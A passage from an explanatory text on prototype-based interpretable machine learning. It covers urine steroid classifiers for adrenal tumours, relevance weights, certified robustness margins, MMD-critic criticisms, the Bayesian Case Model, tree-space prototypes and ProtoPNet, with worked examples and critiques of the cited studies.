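The stronger evidence comes from EURINE-ACT, a prospective study reported in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas* (Bancos, Taylor and colleagues, 2020). It included 2,017 adults with newly discovered adrenal tumours at 14 specialist centres, and 98 of them turned out to have adrenocortical carcinoma. The laboratory now measured 15 steroids on a more widely available type of machine, and the researchers retrained the classifier on 139 earlier patients. The classifier turned each new patient's distances from the carcinoma and adenoma prototypes into a score and sorted patients into high, moderate and low risk. The laboratory did not know the diagnoses, and the treating doctors did not see the scores.

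| Result | Patients with this result | Of these, carcinomas | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour of 4 cm or more | 488 | 96 | 19.7% |
| Suspicious scan | 493 | 97 | 19.7% |
| High-risk urine profile | 240 | 83 | 34.6% |
| 4 cm or more and suspicious scan | 247 | 95 | 38.5% |
| All three | 106 | 81 | 76.4% |

The urine test flagged 85 per cent of the carcinomas and only 8 per cent of the other tumours. Even so, two thirds of the people it flagged did not have adrenocortical carcinoma, because carcinomas made up 5 per cent of these patients, compared with 31 per cent of the 2011 group. The test was most useful for patients who already had a large tumour and a suspicious scan. Among them, it cut false alarms from 152 to 25, but it also failed to flag 14 carcinomas, 12 of which it rated as moderate risk. Bancos and colleagues suggest that doctors review such patients individually.

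The study also included 65 patients with other cancers in the adrenal gland. Scans looked suspicious in 63 of them, but the urine test rated 7 as high risk and 30 as low risk. The classifier has prototypes only for adrenocortical carcinoma and adenoma, so it can only show which of the two a profile is closer to. "Low risk of adrenocortical carcinoma" was correct for all 30, but a patient who took it to mean "probably benign" would have been wrong.

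Bancos and colleagues recommend using the urine test together with CT. Their study measured how accurate this combination is, but because nobody acted on the scores, it could not show whether patients do better with the test. They also recommend raising the CT density above which doctors treat a tumour as suspicious from 10 units to 20. A 2026 review, *Clinical Application of Steroid Profiles and Their Interpretation in Adrenal Disorders*, discusses EURINE-ACT but still lists a density of 10 or less among the signs of a benign tumour. *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Novel Tool* (Chortis, Bancos and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to detecting carcinomas that return after treatment. *Endocrine and metabolic determinants of cardiometabolic risk in mild autonomous cortisol secretion* (2026) uses samples from 1,305 of the EURINE-ACT participants to study mild cortisol excess.

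### Prototypes that leave their class

In the worked example, one training step moved the benign prototype to a THS level of −0.32, and further errors of the same kind would lower it further, whether or not any adenoma patient has such a level. In *Generative versus Discriminative Prototype Based Classification*, Hammer, Nebel and colleagues (2014) examined how far training can move prototypes away from the data. They point out that GLVQ has a mild tendency to keep prototypes near their own class, because a small d⁺ reduces the training loss. Robust soft LVQ, a related method that maximises the probability of the correct labels, has no such tendency and can place prototypes outside the data.

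They tested both methods on 215 samples, predicting each sample's fat content from its light spectrum at 100 wavelengths. A prototype for such data is itself a spectrum, so it can be plotted next to the real ones. When the methods were trained only to separate the classes, the prototypes had a conspicuous shape unlike any measured spectrum. This shape helped to tell the classes apart, but it would have misled a chemist who took the prototype for a typical sample.

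Hammer and colleagues then added a second aim to the cost:

E = (1 − α) · E_discr + α · E_repr

E_discr is the original cost function. For GLVQ, E_repr is the sum of d⁺ over all training cases, which is small when prototypes lie close to the examples of their class. As Hammer and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1, the prototypes came to look like class averages and accuracy fell. On artificial data with two overlapping clouds of points, by contrast, accuracy hardly changed. How much accuracy is lost by making prototypes more typical therefore depends on the data, and one has to measure it in each case. Choosing α is also difficult, because the two terms are on different scales and even a small α can change a GLVQ model drastically. For future work, Hammer and colleagues suggest requiring correct classification and looking for the most typical prototypes that achieve it.

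Arlt and colleagues describe their prototypes as typical representatives of the two kinds of tumour, but they trained the prototypes to separate the classes, so the profiles may not be typical. This does not affect their medical conclusions, which rest on the relevance weights and the patients' own steroid levels. A laboratory that wanted to show patients a typical carcinoma profile would do better to use the median of real carcinomas. Another reason to use the median is that, in the matrix version, a prototype can have any value for a steroid with no relevance, because that value does not affect any distance.

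### Relevance weights that could have been different

Suppose THS and 5-PT had equal values in every training patient and in both prototypes. Let Ω have a single row (a, b), so that the program multiplies the difference in THS by a and the difference in 5-PT by b, adds the results and squares the sum. Because the two differences are always equal, only a + b affects the distance. Each training patient therefore gets the same distances and label with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). Yet THS has 100 per cent of the total relevance with (1, 0), none with (0, 1) and 50 per cent with (0.5, 0.5). The program could label a new patient with high THS and normal 5-PT as malignant with the first row and benign with the second.

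*Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures* (Strickert, Hammer and colleagues, 2013) describes mathematically which changes to such a transformation leave its results on a given dataset the same. This ambiguity is especially serious when there are more features than cases, as with gene expression. The paper's remedy is regularisation, which adds a requirement that selects one of the equivalent solutions. In the example, minimising a² + b² with a + b = 1 gives (0.5, 0.5). Dividing the relevance equally is a sensible convention, but we still cannot tell from the data which of the two steroids matters.

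Training can also concentrate relevance on too few features. In *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010) found that matrix learning tends to eliminate too many dimensions, which can reduce accuracy and make training unstable, and they added a term to the training objective to counteract this. A steroid with low relevance may therefore be informative but redundant. In *Valid interpretation of feature relevance for linear data mappings*, Frenay, Hofmann and colleagues (2014) address the common practice of treating such weights as a direct measure of importance. Reporting the lowest and highest relevance a feature can have among equivalent solutions would be more informative. In the example, that range is 0 to 100 per cent for both steroids.

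The adrenal study had more patients than steroids, so exact ties of this kind were less of a concern, but steroids that rise and fall together can still produce near-ties. Arlt and colleagues reported how often each steroid was among the nine most relevant over their 1,000 runs, which shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of patients but not whether a steroid outside the top nine could have replaced one inside it.

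### How far a case can move before its label changes

Distances to prototypes, whatever the prototypes look like, can guarantee that a small enough change to a case won't change its label. Few other classifiers offer such a guarantee with so little computation. If a case moves by a length r, its unsquared distance to any prototype changes by at most r. Its label therefore cannot change while r is less than half the difference between its distance to the nearest prototype of another class and its distance to the nearest prototype of its own class. This half-difference is the hypothesis margin, and training with the GLVQ cost function tends to increase it.

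The 2 × 1 tile from the workshop was 1 from centroid A and 3 from B, so its margin is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which equals its distance from the border at a width of 3. The 2 × 11 tile was equally far from the border, but its distances to the centroids were about 10.05 and 10.44, so its margin is only 0.2. The margin is never larger than the distance to the border, but it can be much smaller when a case is far from every prototype. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives efficient ways to compute both the exact size of the smallest change that alters a label and lower bounds on it.

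*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) extended such guarantees to classification-by-components (CBC), in which the prototypes, or components, do not belong to particular classes. A class can gain support from the absence of a component as well as from its presence. Similarity is a radial basis function (RBF) that falls exponentially with distance. The paper compared several models on images of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly, the percentage that stayed correct when an attack program altered the image by a distance of up to 1 to try to change the label, and the percentage proven to stay correct under any change of that size.

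| Model | Correct | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| CBC | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| CBC trained for robustness | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |

Plain CBC withstood the attacks best of the three but had almost no certified images. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to their derivation of the bound, which applies the same conservative inequality several times. A low certified figure is therefore only weak evidence that a model is fragile, although a high one proves that it is stable. If a neural network first converts the image into latent features, the guarantee covers changes in those features, which may be large even when the change to the image is small.

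For a steroid profile, a certified radius would be a sufficient explanation in the strict sense, because every profile within it receives the same label. In the matrix version, the radius applies to the weighted distance. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the original prototypes, the carcinoma at (2, 0) has a margin of 0.32, so an error of less than 0.33 in THS alone, or less than 1 in 5-PT alone, cannot change its label. A laboratory could compare these limits with its machine's measurement error and tell the doctor whether repeating the measurement might change the result.

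## Typical and atypical examples chosen to describe a dataset

The steroid prototypes only had to separate two kinds of tumour, which they could do without being typical of either. An analyst who wants to know what a dataset contains can instead pick real examples for how well they describe the data. Nobody can look through a million photographs, but a selection of twenty typical ones doesn't show what the unusual ones look like. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore proposed showing two kinds of example. Their program, MMD-critic, selects prototypes and then "criticisms", real examples that the prototypes represent badly. They argue that people tend to over-generalise from examples and that criticisms can counteract this.

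### Covering a class with few examples

An earlier method needs no criticisms. Bien and Tibshirani look for a small set of real examples that covers each class, where a prototype covers every training example within a fixed distance ε of it. Their program tries to make this total as small as possible:

examples not covered by their own class + coverings of examples from other classes + λ × number of prototypes

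They usually set λ to one divided by the number of training examples, so the last term only breaks ties. No known method solves this problem exactly in reasonable time for large datasets, so the program is greedy. At each step it adds the prototype that improves the total most, and it stops when no addition would improve it.

Suppose a class has ten examples, six at a place A, three at B and one at C, with the places more than ε apart and no other class nearby. With λ = 0.1, a prototype at A covers six examples for a penalty of 0.1, a gain of 5.9. The gains at B and C are 2.9 and 0.9, so the program picks one example from each place. The analyst sees that C exists, but not that A is six times as common. Similarly, the training set of handwritten digits has roughly as many 1s as 0s, but the program chose far more 0s as prototypes because people write 0 in more ways. The analyst can use the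 number of prototypes to judge how varied a class is, but can learn little from it about how common each variant is.

Covering can also leave out a case an analyst would want to see. If two examples of another class also lie at C, a prototype there covers one example of its own class and two of the other, for a gain of 1 − 2 − 0.1 = −1.1, so the program doesn't select that prototype. The lone example at C might be a labelling error, or a correctly labelled case that is easy to confuse with the other class.

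### Matching the proportions

MMD-critic chooses prototypes whose mix resembles the mix of the data. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two examples. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n data points x and m prototypes z, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

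The first term of MMD² is the average similarity among the data points, which doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second term lowers MMD² when prototypes resemble many data points, and the third raises it when prototypes resemble one another. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes a search that starts with an empty list of prototypes and repeatedly adds the data point that lowers MMD² the most.

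If the same ten points have a similarity of 1 within a place and 0 between places, MMD² is the sum, over all places, of the squared difference between a place's share of the data and its share of the prototypes. A single prototype at A gives (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, which is lower than a single prototype at B or C would give. Adding one from B lowers the sum to 0.06, and adding a second from A lowers it to 0.016. A fourth prototype would raise it to at least 0.035.

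The analyst now sees two examples from A and one from B. These show that A is more common than B, but they leave out C, which makes up a tenth of the data. Even in a million records with the same proportions, the three best prototypes would still be two from A and one from B, and the 100,000 records in C would have no representative.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo prove that, for certain kernels, the greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value of the objective, which is the first term of the formula minus MMD². Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, gives the condition that if every example has a similarity of 1 to itself, its similarity to any other example may be at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3). For ten points that limit is 1/1,177, and Jitkrittum asks what happens when n is very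 large. The ten points here do not meet the condition. The proof requires that adding a prototype never make the objective worse, but adding the fourth prototype here does. When the similarities between different examples are all as small as the condition requires, every set of the same size scores almost the same, so it hardly matters which one the program picks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so greedy search may work well without it.

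A later method avoids part of the problem by giving each prototype a weight. Gurumoorthy (2017), in *ProtoDash*, extends the approach to any symmetric positive definite kernel, a much wider family, and treats the prototypes with the lowest weights as the criticisms. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) presents the same algorithm and proves guarantees for it under a looser condition. For the ten points, one prototype from each place, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matches the data exactly, so the analyst sees all three kinds and how common each one is.

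### Finding what the prototypes miss

To choose criticisms, MMD-critic calculates the witness function for each remaining data point x. This is its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ)

With two prototypes from A and one from B, the values are:

| Place | Average similarity to data | Average similarity to prototypes | Witness |
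|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.667 | −0.067 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.333 | −0.033 |
| C | 0.100 | 0 | +0.100 |

The point at C has the largest value, so it becomes the criticism. The program ranks points by the absolute value of the witness and adds a term that rewards variety, which here rules out two criticisms from the same place. A second criticism would be another point from A, where the absolute value is 0.067. But the prototypes over-represent A, and the new example would be identical to two of them. A viewer told that criticisms are the exceptions would misread it. Displaying the sign would prevent this, because a positive value means that the prototypes show too little of something and a negative one that they show too much.

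On photographs of dogs, with similarity computed from the features of an image network, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. They show that the collection contains more than tidy portraits. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to a standard set of small photographs. The aeroplane criticisms had white backgrounds or unusual shapes, from which the survey concludes that most planes in the set are airliners in the sky. This is useful to know because a classifier trained on such pictures could learn to recognise the sky. The survey also says that the sky background is important for the plane, which is true of the photographs but may not be true of a given classifier. MMD-critic selected these examples without using an aeroplane classifier, so finding out whether one relies on the sky would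 require a separate test, such as changing the background and seeing whether the label changes.

Criticisms can reveal only differences that the kernel captures. Suppose the kernel assigns B and C a similarity of 1. Both then have a witness of 0.4 − 0.333 = +0.067, the same size as at A, so C does not stand out. If image features barely reflect a patient's skin tone, for example, the criticisms will probably not show that the dataset has few dark-skinned patients, no matter how many criticisms the analyst requests.

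A large witness value also does not show why a point is unusual. C could belong to a small group of patients, or it could be a scanning fault. In the reviews that NIPS published (2016), a reviewer of the paper complained that the second half of the method looks like an algorithm for selecting outliers, yet the experiments did not compare it with any such algorithm. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo later listed a comparison with outlier methods, using human participants, as future work.

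### Four people and some foxes

The paper tested the prototypes and criticisms in different ways. In the first test, a program classified each postal digit by its nearest prototype, without using criticisms. Its error rate was similar to or lower than those of k-medoids and Bien and Tibshirani's method, and its advantage was clearest with only a few prototypes. This shows that the prototypes represent the digits reasonably well, but not that people learn anything from them.

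The second test was a pilot study with people, and Jitkrittum reproduces the paper's account of it. Each question showed six groups within one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes among foxes, and asked participants to assign a new picture to one of them. Every participant worked under all four conditions. The first three in the table used the same number of images, and the last used 100 per group.

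| Images shown for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Only four people took part, or three according to one of Kim's slides. Each answered 18 questions that counted, for a total of 72 answers if there were four participants. If these were spread evenly over the conditions, the difference between the first two rows would be about two answers. The standard deviations, 20 and 41 percentage points, are larger than that difference. The advantage of selected images over random ones is bigger, but still only a few answers. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo call the study preliminary and said they intended to run a larger one.

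Even a reliable difference would not show whether the selection of the criticisms mattered. As another reviewer pointed out, participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. One participant said that the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features among the prototypes, but any contrasting picture might do that. The pilot did not include a condition with prototypes and randomly chosen extra pictures.

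*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later reported the opposite result. MMD-critic's prototypes scored 53.18 when shown alone, while a mix of three prototypes and three criticisms scored 50.64. The best score, 57.06, came from a mix chosen by attacking an image classifier with small changes to its inputs. The prototypes were images that the classifier still got right after ten steps of the attack, and the criticisms were images it got wrong after one. Such criticisms are hard for the model to classify but not necessarily rare in the data. The two comparisons found small differences in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether adding criticisms usually helps.

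### Whole recipes and lists of ingredients

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) provides better evidence that a real example can describe a group more clearly than a statistical summary. It presents a model designed to find groups in unlabelled data. For each group, the model learns a prototype, which is one of the real examples, and a subspace, which is the set of features that matter for that group. In a collection of recipes, it found a chilli group whose important ingredients were beer, chilli powder and tomato, and whose prototype was a recipe called "Generic Chili Recipe".

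The model assumes that members of a group tend to copy the prototype on the important features and vary freely on the rest. For each feature, it gives every possible value v a weight

g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature is important and v is the prototype's value

g(v) = λ otherwise

In a set of cartoon faces that can be green, orange or blue, let λ = 1 and c = 50. If colour matters in a group with a green prototype, green has a weight of 51 and the other colours 1 each, so the expected share of green faces is about 96 per cent. The three colours are equally likely if colour does not matter. A single example may take different features from different groups. For instance, a film fan may share one prototype's taste in horror and another's in action. The program starts from a random arrangement and repeatedly redraws the group assignments, prototypes and important features, favouring combinations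 that fit the data.

Unlike a bare centroid, the model shows viewers which features are important, but the experiment with people did not test this part of the model. Twenty-four participants each assigned each of 16 recipes, shown only as ingredients, to one of four to six groups. The groups were described either by their prototypes' ingredients, without the recipe's name or any marking of the important ingredients, or by latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method that lists a group's most probable ingredients. Both lists had the same length.

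Participants were right 85.9 per cent of the time with prototypes and 71.3 per cent with the LDA lists, or about 165 and 137 answers out of 192 for each format. The difference is much too large to put down to chance, even allowing for a statistical test that seems to treat all 384 answers as independent when each person gave 16 of them. A plausible reason is that the ingredients of a real recipe belong together, whereas a list of the most probable ingredients can mix several dishes. Participants took about 32 seconds per question with either format.

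They also expressed no significant preference for either one. Kim, Rudin and Shah infer that people did not notice how much better they had done with the prototypes. If so, asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out how well they can use it, and the favourable opinions in the fox pilot are weak evidence of usefulness.

The experiment supports using real examples to describe groups of recipes to people who know roughly what goes into a chilli. It is less clear whether a typical patient record would work as well for a doctor, because records contain many measurements with no familiar pattern. In both this study and the fox pilot, people sorted new items into groups found in the data, but were not asked to predict or question a classifier's decision.

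### Prototypes for a forest of decision trees

A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to send a case to a leaf, which gives a label, and the forest combines the trees' labels. A person can easily read one tree but not hundreds. *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Hooker and Wells, 2016) explains a forest with real examples, measuring the similarity of two cases by the fraction of trees in which they reach the same leaf.

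This measure reflects which features the forest uses. A forest trained on the workshop's tiles could learn to split only on width. It would then send the 2 × 1 tile and the 2 × 11 tile to the same leaf in every tree, giving them a similarity of 1, although their heights differ by ten centimetres. Prototypes chosen this way can provide information about the model, while those MMD-critic chooses with an ordinary kernel describe only the data.

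For each class, the program picks the example whose closest neighbours mostly belong to the same class and whose most distant ones mostly do not. If some members of the class are not similar enough to this prototype, the program splits the class in two and repeats the search in each half. Tan and colleagues then classified test cases by their nearest prototype. The table gives the percentage correct, with the number of prototypes in brackets. For their own method, it shows the best of three settings.

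| Dataset | Tan and colleagues | k-medoids | Covering, with forest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, 3 species | 93 (6) | 90 (9) | 97 (26) |
| Diabetes, 2 classes | 72 (2) | 75 (6) | 75 (456) |
| Glass, 6 types | 47 (18) | 56 (18) | 70 (119) |

The iris test set had only 30 flowers, so each difference in the first row amounts to a single flower. The covering method kept 456 of the 461 training examples in the diabetes data, so it barely condensed the data. The new method did badly on the glass data, which Tan and colleagues say needs further investigation. These figures also measure how often the nearest prototype gave the correct class. To judge how well the prototypes explain the forest, one would count how often they gave the same answer as the forest, including where the forest was wrong.

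A later version of the paper added a user study, in which people predicted a tree ensemble's output better from prototypes than from Shapley values, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Unlike the recipe and fox experiments, this study tested whether people could anticipate a model's output, which someone relying on the model needs to do. It covered only tree ensembles and compared prototypes with only one other form of explanation, so it does not show that prototypes would beat a plain statement of the rule, such as "narrower than three centimetres", when a model has such a rule.

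### Looking for errors and missing groups

Random forest similarity can also be used to select criticisms. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) selected prototypes and criticisms for several datasets, including diabetes and German credit records, and found that the criticisms had much higher outlier scores and lay further from the bulk of the training data. The paper presents this as a sign that the method works. The results do confirm that the criticisms are unusual, but this is expected of a method that looks for badly represented cases. The scores do not measure whether a person could use the criticisms to discover a fault in the data.

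A similar gap remains in *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people label next. It compares its typical and atypical samples to prototypes and criticisms, and suggests that seeing atypical ones might help annotators label more accurately. But its experiments assume that annotators never make mistakes, and it leaves the question to future work.

Researchers could set up the experiment without much difficulty by changing some labels in a dataset, removing most of one group, and giving separate sets of reviewers the same number of images, chosen as criticisms, by an ordinary outlier detector, or at random. Counting the faults each set of reviewers found and the valid records they wrongly rejected would answer the objection from 2016. The rejections matter because a reviewer who deletes every odd-looking record as an error may remove the few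 remaining members of an under-represented group.

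## ProtoPNet: recognising birds by comparing image parts

Tan and colleagues chose prototypes for a forest they had already trained, so the forest's decisions never depended on the prototypes. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues built prototypes into a neural network, so that every prediction depended on them. Their design worked on small, simple images. Its successor, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), was the first part-prototype network to become widely known, and most later ones modify it.

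### Prototypes drawn by a decoder

Li and colleagues' network contains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into an image. The two are trained together. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The prototypes are 15 points in this 40-dimensional latent space, so the decoder can draw each of them. To classify a digit, the network computes its squared distance to every prototype. It then scores each digit class by multiplying the distances by learned weights and adding the results. If each class had one prototype, with a weight of −1 for that class and 0 for the others, the network would apply the nearest-prototype rule in latent space.

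Training minimises a cost with four parts:

E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E penalises wrong labels, and R penalises differences between each image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the closest training example, and R₂ is the average squared distance from each training example to the closest prototype. On computer-generated pictures of cars, prototypes trained without R₁ no longer looked like real pictures, and several of those trained without R₂ looked much like one another.

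Using prototypes barely reduced accuracy. The network classified 99.22 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23 per cent for an ordinary network of similar size. In identifying which of 11 angles a car was seen from, the figures were 93.5 and 94.2 per cent, a difference of one picture out of 154.

The drawings could still mislead. One digit prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for the class 2, −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. The weights multiply distances, so being far from this prototype counts against all three classes, but more against 7 and 8 than against 2. Li and colleagues point out that the drawing resembles a 7 if one hides its tail and an 8 if one joins its ends. Someone who saw the drawing without the weights would have no reason to look for these resemblances.

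In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report that when they trained this design on natural photographs of birds, the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes. Digits and computer-drawn cars have plain backgrounds and vary in only a few ways. To draw a convincing sparrow, a decoder also has to reproduce the pose, the light, the feathers and the branch.

### From a photograph to a species

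ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues first posted in 2018 and published in revised form in 2019, has no decoder. It shows pieces of real training photographs and compares parts of images instead of whole images. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. They rotated, distorted and flipped the training images to expand the set from about 30 to about 1,200 per species.

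The backbone is a standard image network already trained to classify everyday photographs. It turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches, each a list of numbers describing one region of the image. ProtoPNet stores 10 prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, each the same size as one latent patch.

For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity score. In the published version the score is

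s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small constant that stops the score from becoming infinite when the distance is zero. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. This number indicates how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the image, regardless of where. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the grid of 49 scores becomes a heat map showing which region matched best.

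In the published version's example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of another sparrow. Solving the formula for d² gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. If ε is much smaller than these distances, its exact value hardly affects them.

Unlike the score in the plain nearest-centroid rule, this score is close to zero for anything far from the prototype. Suppose the workshop used such scores, ignoring ε, as the points for each kind of tile, and converted the points into probabilities with the same exponential formula as before. The 2 × 1 tile, with squared distances of 1 and 9, would be an A with a probability of 64 per cent. The 2 × 11 tile, with squared distances of 101 and 109, would be an A with a probability of 50.02 per cent. Under the plain rule, the probability was 99.97 per cent for both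 tiles. The workshop would still assign the 2 × 11 tile to A, but both of the tile's scores would be close to zero because it resembles neither kind.

The last step is a weighted sum. Each species has a weight for every prototype, and its total is the sum of all the scores multiplied by these weights. The species with the highest total wins. The 2018 version works through a photograph of a Lincoln's sparrow, using a model with larger images and 12 prototypes per species. These are the two best-matching prototypes of the correct species, with the distances and weights worked out from the published scores and points:

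| Prototype | Similarity score | Squared distance | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing and body | 3.758 | 0.024 | 1.05 | 3.938 |
| Head | 2.282 | 0.114 | 1.36 | 3.101 |

Lincoln's sparrow scored a total of 22.749 points, and Henslow's sparrow scored 14.891. The head matched much less closely than the wing but contributed nearly as many points, because its weight was higher. Together the two prototypes supplied 31 per cent of the winning total, so showing only the best matches leaves out most of the sum. Chen and colleagues also show the best matches and the total for the rival species.

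### Training in three stages

In the first stage, the program adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the final weights stay fixed. Each prototype belongs to one species and has a weight of 1 for that species and −0.5 for every other. The program minimises

classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all training images. The separation cost is minus the same average for prototypes of the wrong species. The smaller images use weights of λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, so for an image with a squared distance of 0.3 to its own species and 0.5 to the nearest wrong one, the two weighted costs sum to 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Training therefore pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of its species and pushes all patches away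 from prototypes of other species. Learning vector quantization attracts and repels prototypes in a similar way, but in ProtoPNet the patches move too, because training also changes the backbone.

The cluster cost requires every image to have a patch near at least one of its species' prototypes, but it doesn't require every prototype to be near many images. One prototype could therefore satisfy it for a whole species while the other nine represented rare details. The separation cost also favours features that other species lack. The prototypes thus serve primarily to distinguish species, and a patch labelled "prototypical head of a Lincoln's sparrow" need not be typical.

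In the second stage, prototype projection, the program replaces each prototype with the closest latent patch from a training image of the same species. Each prototype is then identical to a real patch, so the program can display the corresponding part of the photograph. This removes a source of doubt in the earlier design, where the decoder's picture of a prototype could differ from what the network compared.

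Two prototypes may come from the same image patch. When the network correctly identified a common tern, its second- and third-best matches were the same piece of the same photograph, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues point out that such a pair can be treated as a single prototype with a weight of 2.646. A viewer would be wrong to count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

The third stage adjusts only the final weights. It penalises any weight, positive or negative, that links a prototype to a species other than its own, which drives most of these weights close to zero. This is meant to avoid explanations such as "this is a tern because it lacks the wing of a gull". Adjusting the weights also recovers some of the accuracy that the model may have lost during projection.

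### What the projection theorem guarantees

Moving a prototype changes its distances, so projection could change a prediction. The published version includes a theorem on when it does not. The theorem concerns an image that the network classified correctly before projection, and it assumes that:

- each prototype has the same closest patch in the image before and after projection
- each prototype moves by only a small fraction of its distance from that patch, with the limit set by a number δ between 0 and 1
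- the prototypes of the correct species were already within a distance of √(1 − δ) of their closest patches
- every species has the same number of prototypes, m, with a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others.

Under these conditions, the total for the correct species falls by at most

m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other total rises by more than that. If the leading total is ahead by at least twice this amount, the prediction stays the same.

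The theorem guarantees that projection is harmless only when the top species has a large lead. For any δ between 0 and 1, the product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is greater than 2. With ten prototypes per species, the bound is therefore more than 6.9 points, and the required lead is more than 13.8 points, however little the prototypes move. With the 12 prototypes of the Lincoln's sparrow model, the required lead would be more than 16.6 points. That bird's lead was 7.9, but the comparison is only rough because the program had retuned the weights by then. When the lead is too small for the guarantee, one has to measure accuracy before and after projection.

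### Accuracy and cropped photographs

In the 2018 version of the paper, ProtoPNet classified 71.4 per cent of whole bird photographs correctly, compared with 70.4 per cent for the same backbone without prototypes. On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet scored 74.5 per cent and the plain backbone 76.4 per cent. The plain backbone's results came from another group's paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. The published version compared six backbones with and without prototypes on cropped photographs, and adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

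The photographs were cropped using boxes that people had drawn around each bird, so most of the background was gone before the network began comparing parts. But the network received no labels for the parts themselves, unlike some earlier systems that learned from photographs with the head and body marked.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network on mammograms, cropped to a square around a marked tumour. It correctly classified tumours as benign or malignant in 82.6 per cent of cases, compared with 84.0 per cent reported for the ordinary network.

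### Used in the prediction, but like an expert?

Chen and colleagues make two claims about their network that need different evidence. The first is that it has "a transparent reasoning process that is actually used to make predictions". The second is that it reasons in a way "qualitatively similar to the way ornithologists, physicians, geologists, architects, and others would explain" a difficult identification.

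The architecture guarantees that the prototypes are used in the prediction. The final sum takes only the similarity scores as inputs, so anyone with the scores and weights can recompute the totals and get the same label. However, the design only guarantees an explanation in terms of latent distances. *This Looks Like That… Does it?* (2021) objects that two images can be close in latent space without sharing any feature a person would recognise.

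Whether the network resembles an expert depends on what it compares. Chen and colleagues give the example of a downy woodpecker whose nearest prototypes included patches of green background from photographs of a warbler and a hummingbird. They note that greenery can help, because it suggests a woodland bird rather than a seabird, but that it can also cause errors because many species live in the woods. The explanation was faithful, since the scores for those patches entered the sum like any others, but few ornithologists would cite leaves when asked which part of the bird identified it.

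The evidence for the resemblance is mostly well-matched pictures. The patches closest to one prototype, for example, all show the white chest of a parakeet auklet. Chen and colleagues did not ask birdwatchers how they identify these species, or test whether people could use the explanations. In the reviews published by the NeurIPS conference (2019), one reviewer remarked that people probably look at fewer than ten regions, and asked how Chen and colleagues had chosen that number.

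The display is perhaps most useful when the network makes a mistake. For example, the network labelled a Wilson's warbler as a prothonotary warbler, by 18.698 points to 15.979. According to the scores, the bird's head matched a prothonotary head better than it matched two of the head prototypes of its own species. A developer can see which comparison went wrong, but not whether colour, shape or lighting made the heads seem similar.

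### Fewer prototypes, shared between species

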